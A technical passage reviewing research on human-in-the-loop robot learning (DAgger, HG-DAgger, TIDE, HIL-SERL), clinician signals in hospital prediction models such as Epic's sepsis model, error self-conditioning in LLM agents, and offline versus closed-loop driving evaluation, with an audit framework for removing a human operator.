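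The expert's share of control must also shrink towards zero. Ross and colleagues show that the situations the robot meets with the expert's help differ from those it meets alone by at most $2(1-(1-\beta_i)^T)$, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap), where $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of control in training round $i$ and $T$ is the number of steps in the task. If the expert controls 1% of the steps in a 100-step task, she acts at least once in about 63% of runs, and the bound is 1.27. The actual difference may be much smaller, but a low share of human control isn't enough to show that the robot would meet the same situations alone.

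Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, using linear models. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human provided the correct steering. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more data because the human's laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right against one, which never happened in the demonstrations. DAgger put Mario in that situation during training and recorded what the expert would do. Letting the expert act occasionally in the early rounds gave slightly better results than leaving the learner in control (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), possibly because the learner otherwise collected too many examples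 of Mario stuck in the same place.

### Letting the human decide when to act

A planning program can supply an action for any situation, but people find it hard to choose good actions when they aren't in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a driver gets no feedback when her steering doesn't affect the car. If control switches at random between her and the machine, the car seems to respond late, and she may overcorrect. The training data then contain her overcorrections.

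In their method, human-gated DAgger, she takes control when she judges the situation unsafe and keeps it until the situation is safe again. The component trains on the initial demonstrations and on these recoveries. In the notation for the packing arm, each round adds

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\, \pi_H(s_t)) : I_H(s_t) = 1\},$$

where $s_t$ is the full situation and $o_t$ is the part that the component observes. Everything the robot did by itself is left out.

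This probably gives better answers, but in fewer situations. If the operator lets the arm continue, she provides no example, even if she would have done something else. DAgger's guarantee assumes an answer for every situation, so it doesn't apply directly. Kelly and colleagues also say the method is unsuitable where people can't recognize unsafe situations and react quickly.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and ordinary imitation on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All three methods started from the same policy, which had learned from 10,000 examples of human driving, and then added about 2,000 examples in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag in the car's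 response had made the human's examples worse.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, with a safety driver watching throughout. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the imitation policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the car to draw statistically reliable conclusions.

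Takeovers can also show where a component is unreliable. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took over. They used the average disagreement from the last quarter of these takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the policy had about 7.5 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold, and 0.6 when it started below it. They suggest a future system could use such a warning to switch to a more cautious controller.

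### Keeping the robot's actions, with labels

HG-DAgger discards more of the robot's experience as the robot improves. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a session in which the human controlled only 3.69% of the recorded steps. Their system, TIDE, trains on both the human's and the robot's actions, using provenance labels to tell them apart.

TIDE starts with a large pretrained model that has already learned the task from demonstrations. The model outputs *chunks* of 50 actions. A chunk $A$ gets the label

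$$\ell(A) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the human chose all 50 actions,} \\ 1 & \text{if the robot's policy chose all 50,} \\ \varnothing & \text{if the chunk contains both.} \end{cases}$$

TIDE leaves out mixed chunks and trains the model on the rest, with the label as an extra input. The model can then learn that people and the robot act differently in similar situations. When the robot is working, the label is always set to "human", so the model produces the kind of action it has learned to associate with people.

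The label records who acted, regardless of how good the action was, so even a clumsy correction counts as human. At 30 steps per second, a chunk lasts about 1.7 seconds, and a takeover shorter than that produces no human-labelled chunk.

Gu and colleagues tested TIDE with a pair of robot arms on four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, putting a towel on a hanger, and packing a metal chain into a box. The screwdriver-bit session produced 41 successful episodes with 21.6 minutes of recorded work, and the human was in control for about 48 seconds of that time.

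TIDE gives the human's and the robot's actions equal weight within the live data, so that the robot's don't dominate. It draws five-sixths of its training examples from the live session and the rest from the original demonstrations. Roughly 42% of the training examples therefore came from the human's 48 seconds of actions. While the robot worked, a separate process trained the model and produced a new version after every five successful episodes. The robot switched to the new version only between episodes. Each task's session, including training, took less than an hour on eight H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips.

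The final comparison tested each method without human takeovers, with 20 trials per task from the same set of starting positions. TIDE did better on all four tasks than the version it started from. It also did better than a version trained on a matching amount of new demonstrations for the same number of training steps. This is fairly good evidence that the robot learned something from live practice that more demonstrations didn't teach it.

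Gu and colleagues also tested the screwdriver-bit task with parts of the method removed. The task has two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, so 20 trials contain 40 milestones.

| Live data used in training | Milestones reached | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human and robot actions, with provenance labels | 32 of 40 | 80.0% |
| Human and robot actions, without labels | 26 of 40 | 65.0% |
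| Human actions only | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |

A plausible explanation is that without labels, the model imitates the robot's fumbling before a rescue as if a person had demonstrated it. Training only on human actions avoids this but discards almost all of the live record. The labels may let the model learn from the robot's experience without copying the robot's style. But the differences are only five or six milestones on one task, and with 20 trials they could easily be due to chance.

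### Updating during the session or afterwards

Unlike training on ordinary demonstrations, TIDE used data from supervised live work and updated the model while that work continued. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gu and colleagues ran a control condition in which the robot used its starting model for a whole session of the same length, under the same kind of supervision. They trained the model only after the session, with the same method, data-selection rules and number of training steps.

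This method did about as well as TIDE. The two made equal progress with the screwdriver bit and with hanging the towel, and TIDE made more on the other two tasks. TIDE completed four more trials out of 80, two on the chain and one on each towel task. Both methods made more progress than extra demonstrations did on every task, so the source of the data seems to have mattered more than immediate updating.

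A longer session might give a different result. DAgger uses repeated rounds because an improved policy reaches new situations, but a policy may not change enough within an hour for this to matter much. With the screwdriver bit, TIDE could have produced only about eight new versions of the policy. Gu and colleagues didn't repeat whole sessions, so it's unclear how much the results would vary from one session to another.

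For the packing arm, training after the shift would be simpler and would give engineers time to test each version before installing it. Updating during the shift could reduce the operator's work sooner. Takeovers with the screwdriver bit became less frequent during the session, but that measures the operator's workload, not what the robot can do alone.

TIDE's results come from one robot platform and one type of model. TIDE also keeps only episodes that the human confirmed as successful, which can bias the data. If the operator rescues the arm and the carton gets packed, the record contains both the arm's actions and her recovery. If she can't save the carton, TIDE discards the episode, so the training data may lack situations that neither she nor the arm can handle.

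### Learning from failures

A robot shouldn't imitate failed attempts, but it can still learn from them what to avoid. This requires a training method that can judge actions. Reinforcement learning judges them with a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that combines reinforcement learning with human takeovers. A separate classifier uses camera images to detect when the task is complete, and then gives a reward. One store of data starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a second holds the robot's own experience, including its failures. Human corrections go into both. Each training step draws half its examples from each store, so human actions keep a large influence even when takeovers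 are rare.

The operator can distort the value function. If the operator repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, training credits the earlier situations with a success that the robot might not have achieved alone. Luo and colleagues warn that this inflates the value estimates and makes training unstable, especially early on. They recommend short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

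HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each task, including inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%. On all but two tasks, the imitation policies were trained using HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of human takeovers. HIL-SERL also completed tasks faster, averaging 5.4 seconds against 9.6 for imitation learning. Its training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt.

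The table shows success rates on three tasks. The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL without corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting computer memory | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 100% |

The robot therefore needed corrections to learn the dashboard task but not the pan task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed every trial on all three tasks. HG-DAgger did worse than HIL-SERL, but it both discards the robot's actions and has no reward, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

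Luo and colleagues' main results appear to describe the robot working alone, and takeovers had fallen to zero by the end of training. But the evaluation protocol is in a supplement, and the main text doesn't explicitly rule out takeovers during the 100 trials. People still reset some of the tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares a newer method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks, is clearer about some of its tests. When the researchers removed parts of their method to see what each contributed, they evaluated the final policies separately, without human intervention.

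Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses failures differently. It is a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. People label each episode as a success or a failure, and a value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a heavy penalty for failure. Training then gives each action the text label "Advantage: positive" if its result was sufficiently better than the value function predicted, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is working, the label is set to positive.

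Amin and colleagues give the positive label to every action recorded as a human correction, whatever the value function estimates, because they assume the expert's corrections are good. They don't expect corrections to be enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and they use the robot's own attempts to improve details such as speed.

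The method retrains the model between rounds of data collection. It starts from the original pretrained model each time, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift. Training on live data more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In box assembly, successful tasks per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Each of those rounds included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections.

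In two experiments, the robot improved without human corrections. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. In the other experiment, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time under a strict definition of success.

These two experiments show that the robot could improve from its own attempts, but people still judged the results and reset the task. Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Their main text doesn't explicitly rule out human takeovers during the final measurements, so it is less clear than in Gu and colleagues' tests whether the robot worked without them.

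*FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts to train a value function but lets the policy imitate only demonstrations and successful attempts. Its robot puts wireless earphones into a case. Training on recordings alone gave a success rate of 86%, and live practice raised it to 90%. The gains were larger when people deliberately disturbed the task. When someone rearranged the tray while the robot was reaching for something, it recovered in 88% of 50 trials, up from 70%. When someone pulled out an earphone that was already in place, recovery rose from 86% to 92%. Success rates from undisturbed trials can therefore understate what live practice adds, since those trials may give the robot little to recover from.

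### Sharing experience across many robots

A single supervised arm encounters unusual situations only occasionally, but several robots can share their experience. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports training one policy on data from 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. The data included the robots' own attempts and human takeovers. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on the long tasks. It is unclear from the abstract whether a person could intervene during the tests behind that figure, so the figure isn't clear evidence of how well the robots would work alone.

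A larger fleet doesn't necessarily need more people to correct it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 robots that improve a shared policy during deployment without learning from additional expert actions. Data from such fleets could show what happens after errors that a supervisor would normally have corrected, as long as nobody steps in for other reasons.

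## Working out what the component loses when the human is removed

Records of takeovers show when the operator moved the arm, but she also affects its inputs in ways that leave no label. A person working beside a component can do at least five things for it:

- *She chooses which cases reach it.* The operator might take torn packets and oddly shaped toys off the conveyor before they get to the arm. Suppose these make up 5% of items, and the arm would drop 20% of them but drops only 2% of the rest. When she leaves, its error rate rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the same goods arrive at the warehouse.
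- *She corrects errors before they spread.* Without her, the arm starts to meet the results of its own errors, such as a carton with a leaning bottle in it.
- *She adds information through her own actions.* If she slows the conveyor whenever she sees glass coming, the arm may learn to grip gently when the belt is slow. After she leaves, the belt always runs fast, and the arm grips vases as hard as tins.
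- *She adapts to its habits.* She may have noticed that the arm grips bottles better when their labels face the camera, and started turning them that way. People who use a chatbot or a brain decoder also learn what works. Without her, bottles reach the arm facing in every direction.
- *She provides the labels it learns from.* Her corrections, and her judgement that a carton is well packed, become training data. When she leaves, the arm's inputs don't change straight away, but engineers lose their usual means of retraining it and of noticing that it has got worse.

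### What happens to errors that nobody catches

Suppose the arm makes an error in 2% of cartons and the operator catches 95% of these errors. Then $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, or 0.1%, of cartons leave the warehouse with an error. Without her, the figure is 2%, twenty times as high, even if the arm's inputs stay the same. An operator who caught 99% of the errors would hide more of the problem, and failures would rise a hundredfold when she left.

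The inputs probably won't stay the same, because an uncorrected error can make the next task harder. A smashed bottle, for example, leaves wet glass on the bench. Let $p$ be the arm's error rate after a carton that ended well, $q$ its error rate after an uncorrected error, and $c$ the share of errors that the operator catches. In the long run, the share of cartons that end in an uncorrected error, $f$, satisfies

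$$f = (1-c)\,\big[(1-f)\,p + f\,q\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{(1-c)\,p}{1-(1-c)(q-p)}.$$

The table uses $p = 2\%$, with $c = 95\%$ while the operator is there and $c = 0$ after she leaves.

| Error rate after an uncorrected error, $q$ | Failures with the operator | Failures without her | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.100% | 2.0% | 20 times |
| 50% | 0.102% | 3.8% | 38 times |
| 90% | 0.105% | 16.7% | 159 times |

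The failure rate with the operator is almost the same in every row, so a warehouse can't use it to predict whether the arm alone will fail in 2% of cartons or in 17%. More supervised work won't settle the question quickly, because 10,000 supervised cartons would include only about ten uncorrected errors, and so only about ten chances to see how the arm copes after one.

This calculation assumes the operator is equally likely to catch every kind of error. In practice she probably catches the obvious ones, like a smashed bottle, and misses small ones, like a crooked label. Removing her would then add mostly serious errors, and the harm would grow faster than the number of failures.

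### Information hidden in clinicians' orders

Hospital records contain much information that comes from staff rather than directly from patients. If a doctor thinks a patient looks ill, she may order a blood test at four in the morning. The record then contains the test, its result and the time. A model trained on many such records can learn that a test at that hour is a bad sign, and so use the doctor's worry even though no input describes it.

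Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in 2005 and 2006. They asked how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, knowing only that someone had ordered the test helped to predict survival. They could compare the timing of the order with the test's result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of them.

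The effect can be large for white blood cell counts. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival also varied with the time since the previous test. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, far below that of patients with abnormal counts who hadn't had the test for at least a year.

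Their models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict from staff actions without test results. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million hospital stays, using basic facts about the patient and admission, plus the first day's charges. A charge might show that a hospital ran a blood test for heart damage, but not what the test found. The networks also had no vital signs or doctors' notes.

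The table compares them with published models that used full records. It gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Outcome | Charges and admission details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |

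The networks came fairly close, but models with only demographic and admission details already achieved most of this performance, so clinicians' decisions don't explain all of it. The comparison is also rough, because the full-record models came from two hospitals and the charges came from 973.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how a model could change the behavior it depends on. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. To find out why, the doctor may then run further tests that she wouldn't normally have run, so the model's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

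### A sepsis model before and after clinicians act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sells a model meant to warn staff about it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. The model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and the researchers measured its accuracy with different cutoffs.

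| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than guessing.

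Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review that she and her colleagues suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A spokesperson for Epic replied that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported that it benefited patients.

The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 isn't a clean measure of how much clinicians contributed to the model's accuracy. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an earlier cutoff also changes the mix of patients and how far ahead the model has to predict. The scoring method may have contributed as well, because Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others went home after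 a median of 86, so the others may have had far more time to reach a high score by chance. Their study is good evidence that this model was of little use before clinicians acted, but weaker evidence about the reason.

The result also doesn't hold for every sepsis model. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers moved the cutoff to the first relevant order. The AUC fell by at most 0.03 in any system.

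Even so, the new figures may make the model look somewhat better than it is, because they use the highest score from each visit. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version in another hospital system without showing staff its scores. Its AUC was 0.86 by the highest score per stay but only 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. Wong and colleagues got higher AUCs for separate predictions, between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients. They didn't report results for separate predictions in the period before clinicians acted.

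None of these studies removed the clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second version still uses staff actions such as giving medication and performing procedures. A worried nurse may also take a patient's temperature more often before anyone places an order, so cutting off the data at the first order would still leave this sign of concern in it. A ward where nobody decided what to measure would lose such signs, the orders themselves, and the results of the tests ordered.

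### Losing the labels

The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used also depends on clinicians' actions. A patient counted as septic if organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If staff stopped doing this, the ward's recorded sepsis rate would fall to zero, and the model would have no positive examples for retraining.

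A live model can also influence its own labels. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff saw the second version's alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders would help the patient count as a confirmed case, so the alert would be scored as correct. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

Labels can be late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model that uses this definition as its label and predicts it two hours ahead could still be five hours behind these clinicians. If a hospital then relied on the model alone, its records would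 contain fewer early treatments to learn from.

The packing arm has a similar problem when customers complain about dented tins. The operator would have corrected the arm's grip, and her corrections would have become new examples. Once she has gone, the complaints may arrive weeks later, and only from some of the affected customers. Software agents have a milder version of this problem when they work longer between users' replies, as Cursor expects its agents to do.

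The component's own judgements won't replace hers as labels, because the component will tend to approve the errors it can't recognize. But engineers can remove some of the five contributions and keep others. For example, a person could inspect a random sample of finished cartons and supply labels without correcting anything while the arm works.

### When an agent reads mostly its own text

Before a language model writes anything, it reads its *context*, the text of the task so far. In a chat, part of that text comes from a user, who may point out a mistake or change the request. An agent working alone still receives results from its tools but no further messages from a user, so its context fills up with its own plans, summaries and errors.

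In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

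The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Carrying an old error forward therefore didn't make a later turn count as wrong. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history grew.

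Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier output contains mistakes. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, got worse as errors accumulated in it.

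The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, so in the formula above, $q$ was no higher than $p$ for these models on this task. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason they give is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models handle each turn as a new problem. Telling other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

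Asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often made errors during the check. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this approach suits the task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

Shortening an agent's context may not suit every task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents performed worse with a shortened context, apparently because they lost their own earlier reasoning. The paper attributes the decline over long tasks more to the number of steps than to the length of the text. The two results are compatible, since old text can contain both errors that mislead an agent and reasoning it still needs.

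There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that self-conditioning, or something like it, appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They made these judgements by hand, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it never knew the right answer, rather than because the first mistake caused the second.

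*ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, made errors in ordinary runs, using another language model to judge each step. The judge found at least one error in 79% of runs on a tool-use test and in 96% of runs on a customer-service test, and Qwen3-8B often failed to recover by itself. A user's corrections matter when a model makes frequent errors and doesn't reliably recover from them, though stronger models presumably make fewer errors.

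Average scores can hide the worst cases. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business by itself. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop of bad behavior in some runs and rarely got out. These loops had no clear connection with the context window being full. A person checking the business once a day could probably have ended such a loop with one message.

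The survey also notes that when an agent summarizes old text to save space, it may drop a safety instruction that hasn't mattered for a while. A user who occasionally repeats the instruction restores it to the context, perhaps without knowing it had disappeared.

It's hard to say how much this affects current reasoning models. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues used simple sums and models from 2025, and it never included a human. It shows that a model's own errors can make its inputs worse, and that training or software can prevent this in at least one case.

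### When removal makes the inputs simpler

The human can make the component's work harder as well as easier. Two operators may correct the same leaning bottle differently, one by straightening it and the other by taking it out. An abrupt handover may leave the gripper half open above a carton, in a position the arm would never have reached by itself. Waiting for a person can also cause problems. If a travel agent's software waits two hours for approval of a booking, the seat may be gone, and the software then has to handle an error message it would otherwise never have received.

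Some of the component's errors will therefore disappear when she leaves. Let $e$ be its error rate beside her, $c$ the share of errors she catches, and $h$ the share of errors that her presence causes. If errors don't make later tasks harder, the failure rate is $e(1-c)$ with her and $e(1-h)$ without her. Removing her lowers it only if

$$h > c.$$

Removing an operator who catches 95% of errors would help only if she also caused more than 95% of them, which is hard to believe. But a tired supervisor might catch 30% of errors and cause 40% through clumsy handovers. With an error rate of 2%, the team would then fail in 1.4% of tasks and the component alone in 1.2%. Removal is most likely to help where people rarely catch errors but often interrupt.

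Before removing the operator, engineers can check whether errors are more common after handovers. They can compare the component's error rate just after handovers with its rate at similarly difficult moments in uninterrupted work, since people tend to take over when the task is already difficult. If errors are more common after handovers, a smoother handover might solve the problem while keeping the operator's corrections.

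### Auditing each input

An auditor goes through the inputs one at a time and works out what would happen to each without the human. The usual check for data leakage can't replace this audit, because it looks for information that wasn't yet available when the model made its prediction, such as a discharge code. As Yang and colleagues point out, a doctor's order may already be in the record by then, so it passes the check even though it reveals what the doctor suspects.

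1. **List everything the component receives.** The list should include the time at which each input arrives, gaps in the data, the component's own earlier outputs and the labels for retraining. It should also cover the decision to use the component at all, since a person may be choosing the cases.

2. **Trace each input to its source.** For a blood test, Yang and colleagues recommend finding out whether staff ordered it as part of a routine, under a fixed protocol or because they suspected something. They also separate the time when staff collected the sample from the times when the result existed and when the model could see it. For the arm, engineers could watch the operator for a day and note everything she touches, including things that have nothing to do with takeovers.

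3. **Predict what happens when she leaves.** The input may stay the same, disappear, arrive at a different time, or keep arriving with a different meaning. Changes of meaning are the easiest to miss. A belt that now runs fast all day still sends the arm a perfectly ordinary number.

4. **Measure how much the component relies on it.** Engineers can hide the input from the trained component, then retrain a version without it to see whether other inputs can take its place. They can also do the reverse, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did, and train a version mainly on traces of human activity. If it does nearly as well as the full version, the full version may depend on the human too. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses of this general kind, which measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

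5. **Test on records from before the human acted.** Nobody can observe the moment when a doctor first becomes worried, so Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a visible sign in advance, such as the first relevant order, and repeating the analysis with other signs. If the result depends heavily on which sign the engineers choose, they don't yet know how the component performs without her judgement.

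No single measurement in the fourth step is enough to show how much human judgement contributes. For example, a doctor's worry about a patient can lead to both new orders and extra temperature readings, and deleting the orders leaves the readings in the record. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against estimating the contribution from one such deletion or from a ranking of the most important inputs.

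For the packing arm, part of the finished audit might look like this:

| Input | The operator's part in it | Without her | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the carton | She straightens leaning bottles | More leaning bottles | Practice on cartons that she leaves alone |
| Speed of the belt | She slows it for glass | The same speed all day | Retrain without this input, or let a sensor slow the belt |
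| Items on the belt | She removes torn packets | Torn packets reach the arm | Train on them, or install a sorter |
| Position of each bottle | She turns the label to the camera | Labels face every way | Train with bottles in random positions |
| Weight of the finished carton | None | No change | Keep it |
| Label for a good carton | She approves it | No label | Have someone inspect a random sample |

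Each response either replaces what the human supplied, trains the component to work without it, or keeps a person for that part of the work. The warehouse might no longer need anyone to step in when the arm fails, but still need someone to sort the goods before they reach it.

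## Testing without the human, and what to watch afterwards

The audit of the packing arm's inputs gives engineers a list of predictions, such as more leaning bottles once the operator has gone. The engineers can only check these predictions by testing the arm without her. It makes sense to start with tests that can't break anything and move gradually towards the real bench.

| Test | What the component's actions affect | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
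|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out data | Nothing | Whether the component has learned the task from its recordings | What happens after its own errors |
| Replay of logged cases | Nothing, or only its own position | Whether a new version handles difficult moments from the past | How people and objects would have reacted |
| Silent running beside the human (*shadow mode*) | Nothing | Faults and surprises in today's inputs | The consequences of its own actions |
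| No-takeover test in a replica | The replica | Whether errors build up and whether it recovers | Anything the replica leaves out |
| No-takeover test in the real system | The real system, for a short time | Recovery among real people and objects | Rare failures and slow changes |
| Removal of the human in stages | The real system, for as long as the stage lasts | Rare failures, and the loss of the human's other work | Problems that only a later stage will cause |

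A poor result in an early test doesn't always rule a component out. In Frezat and colleagues' fluid simulations, some networks with less accurate individual outputs produced much better simulations.

### How well scores on recordings predict driving

Driving is a good place to compare the first two tests, because researchers can score a model on recordings and then let it drive in a simulator. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared the average squared steering error of 45 models on recordings of expert driving with how often each model reached its destination in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation was only 0.39 in size, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one.

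Two of the models had similar average errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed every time had made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly changed its average.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the score was computed on recordings in which the researchers had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 with recordings from side-facing cameras as well as the front one. Both kinds of recording show the road from positions and angles that a good driver rarely reaches, so they are closer to what a model sees after its own mistakes. Codevilla and colleagues also got better results by counting how often a model's error exceeded 10% of the correct steering angle. This measure picked out the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the squared error did so in 6.

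These improvements partly disappeared on harder routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared the errors of 82 variants of a newer model with their driving scores, which combine distance completed with penalties for infractions. The 10% measure had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score. Another 2018 measure, which only checks whether the model steers left, right or straight, had a correlation of 0.22.

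Aich and colleagues reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much its answers varied. The method also mostly worked well on small real vehicles, but on the longer outdoor routes a plain average error predicted the driving score better.

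Replaying logged cases can be more informative than an average error. NAVSIM, a widely used test, takes a model's plan for the next four seconds and simulates the car following it, while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. The score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores for eight driving systems with their scores in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which traffic reacts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

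Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation across seven systems for an older measure, distance from the expert's path. They report a correlation of −0.36, but the value calculated from their table is about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

Even NAVSIM ranked some systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive had its best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third of the eight systems overall, but it came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution. Driving slightly too slowly makes little difference over four seconds, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

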